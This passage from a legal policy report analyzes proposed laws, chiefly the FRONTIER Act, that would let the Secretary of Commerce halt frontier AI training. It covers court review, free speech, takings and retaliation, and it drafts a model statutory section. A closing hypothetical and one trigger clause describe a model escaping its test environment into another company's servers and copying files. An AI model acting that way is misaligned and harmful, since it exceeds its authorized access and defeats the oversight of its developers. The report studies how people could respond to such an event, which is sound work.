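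If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, or rescinds it on day 44, there is no final order for the company to challenge in court in the ordinary way. A provisional order as short as the 18-day export directive to Anthropic would escape nearly all review. The Secretary could also follow one provisional order with another by citing materially different facts, and only the Secretary would judge how different they were. Two orders in a row could stop a company's training for 90 days before a court reviewed either.

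The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to arrangements of this kind. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency told an Idaho couple to restore a building lot it considered a protected wetland. They faced penalties of up to $75,000 a day, and the agency argued that they could not sue until it chose to enforce the order. The Court unanimously let them sue. It relied on the APA, which Congress can override, so *Sackett* does not invalidate section 8(k), but a developer would cite it to argue for reading that section narrowly.

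Section 8(k)(7) does let courts hear a claim that section 8, or the "structure or authority" of the Secretary, violates the Constitution. This resembles the rule in *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which let a maker of police cameras challenge the Federal Trade Commission's structure in district court without first going through the agency's proceeding. Section 8(k)(7) does not clearly preserve a claim that the law is constitutional but the Secretary used it to punish a company for its political views.

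*Webster v. Doe* would help a company claiming that a halt was political retaliation. The Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly excluded them, and it warned that a law denying him any court for those claims would raise a serious constitutional question. Judges would probably hear the company's claim even if the statute appeared to bar it. Congress can remove the doubt by expressly preserving "any claim under the Constitution".

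A developer could not avoid the bar by calling an ordinary objection constitutional. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court held that an official who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. A claim that the model falls below the computing threshold, or that the Secretary misread the test results, would therefore have to wait for a final order.

The exclusivity clause may also allow review, because section 8(l)(3) lets a developer sue in Washington over an action that does not follow section 8. A provisional order that broke section 8's rules, such as a second order based on the same facts, would be such an action. The government would answer that section 8(k)(1) bars review with only one exception, for constitutional claims, and that a court should not use a general clause to undo a specific bar. The government has the better reading for ordinary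 mistakes, but the two clauses conflict, and a judge troubled by the lack of review could rely on section 8(l)(3).

The simplest fix is to let the developer sue once the department rules on its hearing request, or on day 14 if it hasn't ruled by then. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary followed the required steps and had adequate evidence. This would give the Secretary two weeks without court interference, enough time to secure the weights and examine the developer's logs.

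### Reviewing a final order

After a final order, the federal district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction. It must set a schedule within 10 days, and the losing side may appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment. Using a single court prevents judges in San Francisco and Austin from ruling differently on similar halts, and judges in Washington hear many cases about federal agencies and classified evidence. Constitutional claims may be an exception, since section 8(k)(7) refers to "a court of the United States" without naming one, so a California developer would try to file those claims at home.

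Congress could also send challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, as it did in the 2024 law on TikTok. That saves time by skipping the district court, but appeals judges are poorly placed to hear conflicting expert testimony about a test, so the district court is the better choice for a firm-specific halt. A challenge to a sector-wide halt would depend more on law and policy, so the time saved might outweigh that drawback.

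The judge may set a final order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". This wording comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, and it does not let the judge overturn a halt just because she thinks it was a bad idea. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that an agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

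Courts defer to agencies most on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, because the agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science". Forecasting what a half-trained model will be able to do is a similar judgment. The developer would have a better chance on legal questions, such as whether the model counts as a frontier model, because judges now decide those without deferring to the agency.

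This standard favors the Secretary, but it is less lenient than it sounds. In a 1984 opinion by Antonin Scalia, the D.C. Circuit held that it requires as much factual support as the "substantial evidence" standard used for formal hearings. Anthropic's leaked draft would have the judge decide every question from scratch. That would protect developers better, but one judge would have to choose between competing forecasts of what a new kind of AI system might do.

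The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A final order lasts 90 days, so it could expire before the judge rules, and the government would then argue that there was nothing left to decide. Courts still hear disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a full case, and renewing the order would also leave the court something to decide. A 30-day deadline for the district court would be more reliable than either.

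### Penalties and later challenges

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. That is more than it costs to idle 100,000 chips for a day, but idling 300,000 costs about $21.6 million a day at the same rate per chip, so a company with a cluster that size might find it cheaper to pay the penalty and keep training. The prison term for willful violations would deter most executives. The Attorney General can also ask the court for an injunction. The judge must grant it if the company has violated the order or is about to, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court required that proof because the labor statute had not clearly displaced the requirement, but the FRONTIER Act expressly displaces it.

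A company that wants to argue that the final order was invalid has to do so in its own lawsuit, not as a defense when the government sues it for penalties. The main precedent is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). During the Second World War, Congress let an administrator set maximum prices and sent all challenges to a special court. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer prosecuted for selling beef above the limit, wanted to contest the price rule at his criminal trial. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't, because he'd had a fair chance to contest it earlier.

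Under *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a district court in an enforcement case must decide for itself whether an agency read the law correctly, unless Congress provides otherwise. A clinic had sued over unwanted faxes, and the lower courts treated the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the law as binding because another statute gave appeals courts exclusive power to review the agency's orders. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the exclusive-review statute did not bind the district court to the agency's reading. Section 8(k)(5) provides otherwise, so it should hold for a developer that received the order and could have sued to challenge it.

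Barring a challenge to the order when the government seeks a penalty would be harder to justify for others whom the order binds, such as a cloud company that rents chips to the developer. Only the developer may request a hearing. The cloud company could perhaps sue over the final order, but it would not have seen the evidence. Congress should either give such companies a hearing or let them contest the order in the penalty case.

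Provisional orders are the larger problem. The bar in section 8(k)(5) mentions only final orders, which suggests a company could contest a provisional order as a defense. But section 8(k)(1) allows review of a provisional order only after a final one, and only in the developer's own lawsuit. If no final order followed, an engineer could go to prison for violating a provisional order that no court had been able to review.

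*Yakus* does not go that far, and *Touby v. United States*, the drug case, supports the opposite conclusion. The drug statute also barred courts from reviewing temporary orders, but the Court read the bar as covering only lawsuits filed before enforcement. A defendant could therefore still contest the order at trial, and the Court relied on that in upholding the law. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which involved deported immigrants prosecuted for returning, the Court required some meaningful review of an administrative order before the government could use it to prove a crime. One sentence in the bill could allow any defendant to contest a provisional order that no court has reviewed.

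The FRONTIER Act handles the right to a jury well. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its in-house judges, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the accused to a jury. The bill requires the Attorney General to sue for fines in federal court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the company broke the order, and the judge would set the amount of the fine. The department's own hearing doesn't raise a similar problem because it decides whether the halt continues and cannot impose a fine.

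### Export law and the other bills

Existing export law would protect developers far less. The Export Control Reform Act exempts almost all Commerce Department actions under it from the APA's rules on procedure and judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce plainly exceeded the statute. But the statutory argument seldom works, and the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

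Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June directive, would have run into this obstacle even though its reading of the statute was probably the better one. The directive ended without any promise not to repeat it. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Commerce wrote that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision. Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit on that basis. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the no-fly list after the government removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back.

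A bill with no review clause would favor developers more than the FRONTIER Act does, because the APA would apply by default. A developer could usually sue in its home district as soon as a final order took effect and ask the judge to suspend it. The APA's default rules would govern a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a refused license under the MONITOR Act and an emergency order under the SAFE AI Act, except where those bills set their own.

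The default rules would suit some of the three better than others. A company waiting for a license can lose because the agency does nothing. The APA lets a court compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but judges rarely hurry an agency that has set itself no deadline. A licensing bill should therefore contain a deadline. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start long before most of its other measures, so the first halts might come before the department had published standards for a judge to apply. The statute's own wording on evidence and hearings therefore matters more.

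### Would a stay defeat the halt?

A stay is a court order that suspends another order while a case continues. Under the FRONTIER Act, filing a lawsuit does not stay a halt, and a government that took the danger seriously would want to keep that rule. If the Secretary halted a 35-day training run on day 29 and a judge stayed the halt on a Friday, the run could finish the following Thursday, before an appeals court had read the briefs. The appeals court could still forbid the model's release, but the weights would exist and someone could steal them.

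Section 8(k)(4) allows a stay only if the judge determines that the final order *is* unlawful. Judges normally ask whether the challenger is likely to win, who would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and what the public interest requires. In *Yakus*, the Supreme Court upheld a wartime price law that allowed no temporary stays, which suggests that Congress may impose the stricter rule. But the rule could work badly, because a judge who strongly suspected that a halt was baseless would have to leave it in place or hurry to a final ruling on a thin record.

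The ordinary test is better, provided the statute directs the judge to consider what could happen if training resumed. Congress could add two modest protections. It could keep any ruling against a halt from taking effect for seven days, so that the government has time to appeal. It could also let the judge allow training to continue on condition that nobody uses or releases the model until the case ends. If the halt's only defect is a poor explanation, the judge may not need to lift it. The D.C. Circuit often leaves an agency's decision in force while the agency explains it better, a practice the court set out in *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993).

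With these protections, earlier and fuller review would put little burden on the government and would make a halt harder to overturn. Courts strongly presume that Congress wants them to review what agencies do, and if a statute restricts that review, they may read the rest of it narrowly. Review also helps answer the nondelegation objection, because it lets a judge enforce the limits on the Secretary's power. And a developer with a court date two weeks away has less reason to defy the order or to challenge the whole statute as unconstitutional, which is the only claim the FRONTIER Act lets it bring on day 0.

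The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, supports letting the executive branch temporarily restrict an AI model but calls for mandatory disclosures, access to courts and even congressional overrides. A bill that limits court review can lose support from people who agree with its main purpose. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, Vladeck (2026), a scholar of the federal courts, praised an energy permitting bill's reforms to electric transmission but urged the Senate to wait, partly because the bill would sharply limit courts' power to review unlawful environmental decisions.

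## Could a halt that Congress plainly authorized still be struck down?

It could, but courts would probably uphold the halt if Congress aims the statute at dangerous training instead of at a company or a message. Robert Jackson wrote in the steel seizure case that when a category one act is unconstitutional, it usually means that "the Federal Government as an undivided whole lacks power". A halted developer would therefore have to rely on limits that bind Congress as well as the President. Congress can mostly satisfy the rules on vague laws, delegation and fair procedure by drafting carefully. Free speech is the most serious remaining objection to the statute itself, while claims about property, punishment without trial and federal power are weaker. A retaliation claim is the most likely to defeat a particular order, though it would leave the statute in force.

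### Is training a form of speech?

The closest precedents are about encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a license to export it, and posting a program online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the version programmers read and write. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 in his favor. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so it isn't binding.

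In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati agreed that source code is speech. But code also makes computers do things, and the court held that the government may regulate that function under a more lenient test. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. A law that restricts expression only as a side effect must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict no more expression than that interest requires.

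These cases help developers less than they seem to. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish material that people could read, but nobody can read a trillion model weights. A training halt also would not stop engineers from publishing their code or research. Most of a training run is arithmetic in a data center, and the Supreme Court protects conduct as speech only if it is inherently expressive.

A developer's best reply is that training determines the content of a model's output. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written constitution, and its chief science officer, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), said this training makes Claude follow "a set of normative principles". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer would argue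 that choosing a model's values is the same kind of editorial decision. It could also cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 each year, so only a few large papers paid it. On this argument, a developer needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink, and a compute threshold singles out a few large speakers much as the tax did.

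The government would answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York wanted to close a bookstore for a year because of prostitution on the premises. The closure would also stop the store from selling books, but the Court held that the First Amendment did not apply because the reason for the closure had nothing to do with books. If the Secretary of Commerce halted a training run because the model kept breaking out of its test environment, the reason would likewise have nothing to do with what the model says.

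Scholars disagree about whether a finished model's answers are protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects them, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that they are not protected, because no person decides what the model will say. Few courts have addressed the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Training is further removed from expression than output is, and a training halt would still let the company use its existing models to answer questions. A court would probably either treat the halt as a regulation of conduct or apply the *O'Brien*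 test as a precaution, and a well-supported halt should pass that test.

The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause is harder to defend. It lets the Secretary act because a model might help someone develop a biological weapon, and that help would consist largely of information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court reviewed a law against giving terrorist groups training and expert advice. The law applied to the plaintiffs because of what they wanted to say, so the Court used a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*'s, though it upheld the law 6–3. If a court took the same approach to a halt over weapons advice, the government could still win, since few interests are stronger than preventing mass deaths, but it would have to explain why filtering the model's answers would not be enough.

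A developer would also argue that the halt is a prior restraint. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, requires the government to justify such a restraint promptly before a judge. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days without a judge reviewing it, so it would very likely fail that requirement if *Freedman* applied. This is another reason to let developers challenge an order in court within about two weeks.

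Congress can reduce the free speech risk by adding two sentences to the statute. One would bar the Secretary from basing an order on the viewpoints a model expresses. The other would provide that an order does not restrict anyone from publishing research, source code or opinions. Courts would review a ban on publishing much more strictly than a ban on training, so Congress should not risk the power to halt training by including one, even though a Secretary might fear that a published training method could itself be dangerous.

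### *TikTok v. Garland*

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to shut down TikTok, one of the country's most popular apps. President Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but federal courts blocked the ban because it went beyond the statute, according to the Court's opinion. Officials then spent two years negotiating with TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, over security measures without reaching a deal. In 2024 Congress passed its own law, by 352–65 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate.

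The law made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States as long as China could control it. The ban would start on January 19, 2025, 270 days after enactment, unless ByteDance sold the app on terms that the President approved. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. Congress named TikTok and ByteDance and let the President add other foreign-controlled apps, but only after public notice, a report to Congress and a finding of a significant threat to national security.

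TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users had to file their challenges directly in the D.C. Circuit rather than in a district court. That court rejected all of their constitutional claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. It assumed that the strictest free-speech standard applied and held that the law met it. On December 16, the challengers asked the Supreme Court for an injunction. The Court agreed two days later to hear the case, heard arguments on January 10 and ruled on January 17.

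No justice dissented. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny, which is close to the *O'Brien* test. If a law targets speech because of its content, the government must meet a stricter test by showing that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court did not apply that test because Congress had a reason unrelated to anyone's videos, which was to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

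TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", even when complete evidence is unavailable. It did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive option, and it stressed that the ban was conditional, because ByteDance could end it by selling TikTok. The government had also cited the risk that China would secretly manipulate what users saw, which might have counted as a content-based reason. But the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law to protect users' data alone.

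The decision helps the government defend a halt because it let Congress shut down a technology over a predicted harm. But the justices called their holding narrow and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. They relied heavily on Chinese control of the app, which would be absent in a case about an American developer working in the United States. They also deferred most strongly to a prediction by Congress, and a judge may give less weight to one that a single official makes in a few days.

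Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and welcomed the Court's decision not to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen. He doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive anyway, partly because the government had spent years exploring alternatives. An emergency halt would have no such history, so the statute should make up for some of what is missing. Congress could put its own findings about AI dangers in the act and require the Secretary to explain in every order, not just in renewals, why a narrower measure would not work. A halt under the FRONTIER Act would already be conditional, as the TikTok ban was, because the developer could end it by meeting the order's conditions.

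Winning in court did not put the ban into effect. Trump returned to office three days after the ruling and repeatedly postponed enforcement.

### Would the government have to pay for idle data centers?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer forced to halt training might own billions of dollars' worth of chips that it could not use as planned. But the normal remedy for a taking is money. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that courts have no reason to block a government action as a taking if the owner can sue for compensation. A developer could bring that suit in the Court of Federal Claims, and training would stay halted in the meantime.

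The developer would probably lose that suit too, unless the halt was very long. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, 6–3, because land does not lose all its value if the owner can build on it later. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

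Courts judge temporary bans by three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- **Economic impact.** Chips lose value much faster than land. If a cluster is useful for four years, a 135-day halt consumes about 9 percent of its life and a one-year halt consumes 25 percent. The developer could recover part of that by renting out the chips or using them to run existing models. Courts have rejected claims over far larger losses.
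- **Investment-backed expectations.** A company that bought its chips before Congress passed the statute has a better claim than one that bought them afterward. But the Court wrote in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make them worthless.
- **Character of the action.** The government would be preventing harm, and would not be occupying the data center or using the chips itself.

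The government also has a precedent for closing an entire industry. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered the country's nonessential gold mines to shut, mainly to free miners to dig more useful metals, and the order stayed in force until 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied the mine owners compensation, noting that the government had never taken possession of the mines. A court might defer less to the government in peacetime.

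The answer would change if officials seized the weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case raisins. An order should therefore require the developer to lock up its own saved copies of the weights.

A promise to compensate every halted developer is not worth including. It could cost nearly $1 billion for one large cluster halted for 135 days, and much of the money might go to companies whose carelessness created the danger. The case for paying a developer is better when a court finds that the Secretary lacked adequate evidence. Congress could then cover the rental value of the idle chips, up to a cap. That would give the Secretary some reason to be careful and weaken the due process argument that a wrongly halted company can never get its money back. Congress should at least state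 in the statute that it does not limit suits for compensation, because those suits allow a judge to leave the halt in place.

### Statutes that name a company

The Constitution bars Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes an identifiable person or group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive. To decide whether a law punishes, courts ask whether it resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish.

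Two technology companies have lost on this point. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), because Congress was protecting government computers from a foreign threat and Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else. A 2018 law restricted agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei or hiring contractors that relied on it, and a federal judge in Texas upheld it in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020) for similar reasons.

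A statute that ordered one named developer to stop training would be harder to defend, because it would shut down the company's main business instead of taking away one customer. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's attainder claim even though that law threatened its whole American business. But ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok, and the Supreme Court reviewed only the free speech claim.

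Congress can avoid most of this risk by describing an open class, which new companies can enter and existing members can leave by changing what they do. An example is "any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations." Changing that to "any developer that had trained such a model by January 1, 2027" would close the class and make it look much more like a list of names. The FRONTIER Act is safe here because Congress would define the class and the Secretary would pick the company, and courts have generally applied the attainder rule only to legislatures.

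### Training inside one state

Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, and the relevant one is the power to regulate commerce among the states. A Texas company that trains a model for its own use in a Texas data center, with electricity from the state's separate grid, might argue that no interstate commerce is involved.

*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) is a strong answer to that argument. Two California patients used medical marijuana, as state law allowed, and one grew her own. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could forbid even this, because homegrown marijuana, taken as a whole, could affect the national market. Frontier training has a far more obvious effect on interstate commerce. Developers buy chips from other states and countries, and a model they use only internally can still help build products for a national market.

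The company might also cite *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which five justices concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Congress was ordering people to enter a market in that case, whereas a halt orders a company that is already active to stop, which is ordinary regulation. Congress needs to take care only with clauses that require a company to do something, such as run safety tests. Those clauses should apply only to companies that train covered models or have started to.

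Congress should still expressly connect the statute to commerce. The FRONTIER Act does this in its definition of a model, so a half-trained model may fall outside that definition. Covering training "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce" would be safer, because those words describe the developer's activity and apply from the day training begins.

### A lawful power used against a disfavored company

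A halt can comply fully with a valid statute and still be unconstitutional if the government ordered it to punish a company for its speech. Two federal courts considered such claims in 2026 and disagreed.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. It refused, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Because each statute has its own route to court, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

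Anthropic won the California case in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and violated due process and the statute. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was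 expected to appeal.

Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the second designation 2–1. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the panel's reasoning on free speech. A company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The majority accepted the first two points but not the third. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted against it only when it refused a contract term. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a social media post, but the majority wrote that such language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

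The two rulings differ partly because they applied different statutes. The panel had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law before the panel covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warned that the broader reading could turn a security law into a way to coerce contractors.

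On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The panel's decision matters for training halts because appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the same court. The panel wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon, which was choosing its suppliers, to continue a contract it considered dangerous. That reasoning would not apply to a halt, which would bind even companies that sell nothing to the government. The panel's test for causation would still apply, and a Secretary with solid evidence of danger could satisfy it despite an official's hostile posts. That result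 is reasonable when the danger is real, but a vague or very broad definition of danger makes it easy to find a lawful reason for an order that an official wanted for other reasons.

The litigation was also slow. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court promised a fast schedule but ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued. A provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act would have expired by then.

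Suspicion of one order can make a judge suspicious of the next. After Commerce issued its June export directive, Hegseth wrote that events had proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply chain case, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. A judge reviewing a later order to halt Anthropic's training would hear about all of this.

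Congress can make it harder for officials to use a halt as a pretext for punishing a company they dislike. The statute should prohibit orders based on a developer's speech, its lawsuits or its refusal to sell to the government. It should also require the Secretary to identify other developers whose models show the same danger and explain why the order does not cover them. Either those developers would face a halt too, or a judge would have a written explanation to test. If a developer has good evidence of retaliation, the statute should let the judge look beyond the Secretary's official record, because messages like the ones Lin relied on seldom appear in a formal finding.

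## How would a model section read, and how would it fare in court?

A halt statute that avoids most of the problems in the pending bills could fit on two pages. Attorneys in the House and Senate offices of legislative counsel usually write the bills, following drafting manuals from 1995 and 1997. The manuals long predate *Loper Bright*, but two pieces of their advice still matter for a halt clause. Under the House manual, drafters should use the same word whenever they mean the same thing, so a halt clause should not alternate between "development" and "training" for the same activity. Both manuals also treat an ordinary severability clause as unnecessary. Such a clause keeps the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down one part, and courts presume that anyway. A severability clause is worth including only if it specifies which provisions should stand or fall together.

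Bullock gave newer advice in his critique of the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. The responsible agency might have filled that gap by regulation, but Bullock warned that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read their rulemaking powers broadly. He thought it "far better to have a clear statutory enforcement hook". Courts would be equally skeptical of an agency that tried to derive a halt power from a general power to make rules.

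That earlier draft defined "development" to include "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise substantially modifying the weights", although it used the definition only to decide which state laws to override. Its successor, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, is worse on this point because it dropped the definition.

### An illustrative section

The wording of the sample section below is this report's own, though the figures for harm match the FRONTIER Act's. A complete bill would also need penalties, funding and a duty to test models.

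> **(a) Definitions.** "Training" means any process that changes a model's weights, including an unfinished run. "Covered model" means a model that a developer has trained, is training or intends to train, in or affecting interstate commerce, with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce may by rule change that number to another from 10^25 to 10^27. "Catastrophic harm" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

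Without these words, a developer could argue that an unfinished run is not yet a model or that fine-tuning is not training. The range lets the department adjust the compute threshold within limits that Congress sets.

> **(b) Firm order.** The Secretary may order a developer to stop or suspend the training of a covered model.

This sentence names both the act and its object, which should be enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine for a firm-specific halt.

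> **(c) Sector order.** The Secretary may order every developer in a class that the order defines to stop or suspend training covered models.

A court might refuse to read a power to issue orders against single companies as a power to halt the whole industry. A separate grant of industry-wide power shows that Congress chose to allow such a halt.

> **(d) Trigger.** The Secretary may issue an order only after a covered model (1) enters, however briefly, a computer system that its developer did not authorize it to use, (2) has its weights stolen, or (3) reaches a danger score that the Secretary published in advance.

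Officials can prove each of these events with logs or test records, so a developer would struggle to argue that the trigger is vague. Publishing the score in advance also gives companies fair notice.

> **(e) Finding.** The Secretary must first find in writing that further training would create a serious risk of catastrophic harm that no narrower measure would prevent in time. A risk may be serious even if the harm is unlikely. For a first firm order, a reasonable belief based on evidence is enough. For a sector order, the Secretary must also identify a practice common to the class that creates the risk, and must weigh the order's costs.

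The finding of danger gives the Secretary the guidance that the nondelegation doctrine requires, including the additional guidance needed for an order that would affect a whole industry. It also settles in advance whether a small chance of a very large disaster can justify a halt.

> **(f) Duration.** A firm order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a new finding. A sector order lasts up to 90 days, and only an act of Congress may extend or repeat it.

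Time limits are evidence that Congress weighed the power before granting it. The word "repeat" prevents the Secretary from letting a sector order lapse and issuing another the next day.

> **(g) Congress.** Within three days of issuing or renewing an order, the Secretary must send the order, finding and evidence to the commerce, judiciary and intelligence committees of each House. The Secretary may not renew an order while a report is late.

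Reporting makes it harder to argue that Congress delegated the power and then stopped overseeing its use. Blocking renewals gives the Secretary a reason to report on time.

> **(h) Review.** From the 14th day of an order, a developer may sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must decide within 30 days whether the Secretary followed this section and had enough evidence. A developer may bring a constitutional claim at any time.

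A longer wait for a judge would invite a due process challenge. Allowing constitutional claims from the first day avoids the constitutional doubts that arise when a law appears to deny someone any access to a court.

> **(i) Speech.** No order may rest on a developer's speech, lawsuits or refusal to sell to the government, or on the opinions a model expresses.

This limit answers the free speech and retaliation objections. A judge could enforce it without deciding whether training is a form of speech.

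> **(j) Exclusive means.** No other law authorizes a federal executive officer, including the President, to stop or suspend the training of a covered model because it may be dangerous.

A halt under another law would fall into category three. The clause covers any danger from a model, however distant, whereas the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause covers only an imminent catastrophic risk.

> **(k) Severability.** If a court holds subsection (c) invalid, subsection (b) remains in force. If it holds subsection (b) invalid, subsection (j) ends. If it holds the wait in subsection (h) invalid, a developer may sue at once.

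A judge who rejected one part would not have to guess what Congress wanted done with the others. The exclusivity clause in subsection (j) would also end if the firm-specific power did.

> **(l) Sunset.** This section ends five years after enactment, but any order then in force runs its course.

Congress would have to re-enact the power while its purpose was still current. A court would then struggle to dismiss it as an old law stretched to fit a new problem.

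### An escape during training

Suppose a company called Alder is training a new model with reinforcement learning when the model gets out of its test environment and into another company's servers. Alder notices and shuts it down 20 minutes later. The model has copied some files, but nobody is hurt. Three days later the Secretary issues a firm order suspending the training for 45 days, believing that a model able to do this could also disable a hospital network.

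Alder would gain little by disputing the trigger, because the words "however briefly" cover an escape that ended within minutes. It would do better to challenge the finding, since copying files is very different from killing 50 people. Alder has also offered to finish the run on machines with no internet connection, and it would argue that this narrower measure would prevent any harm in time.

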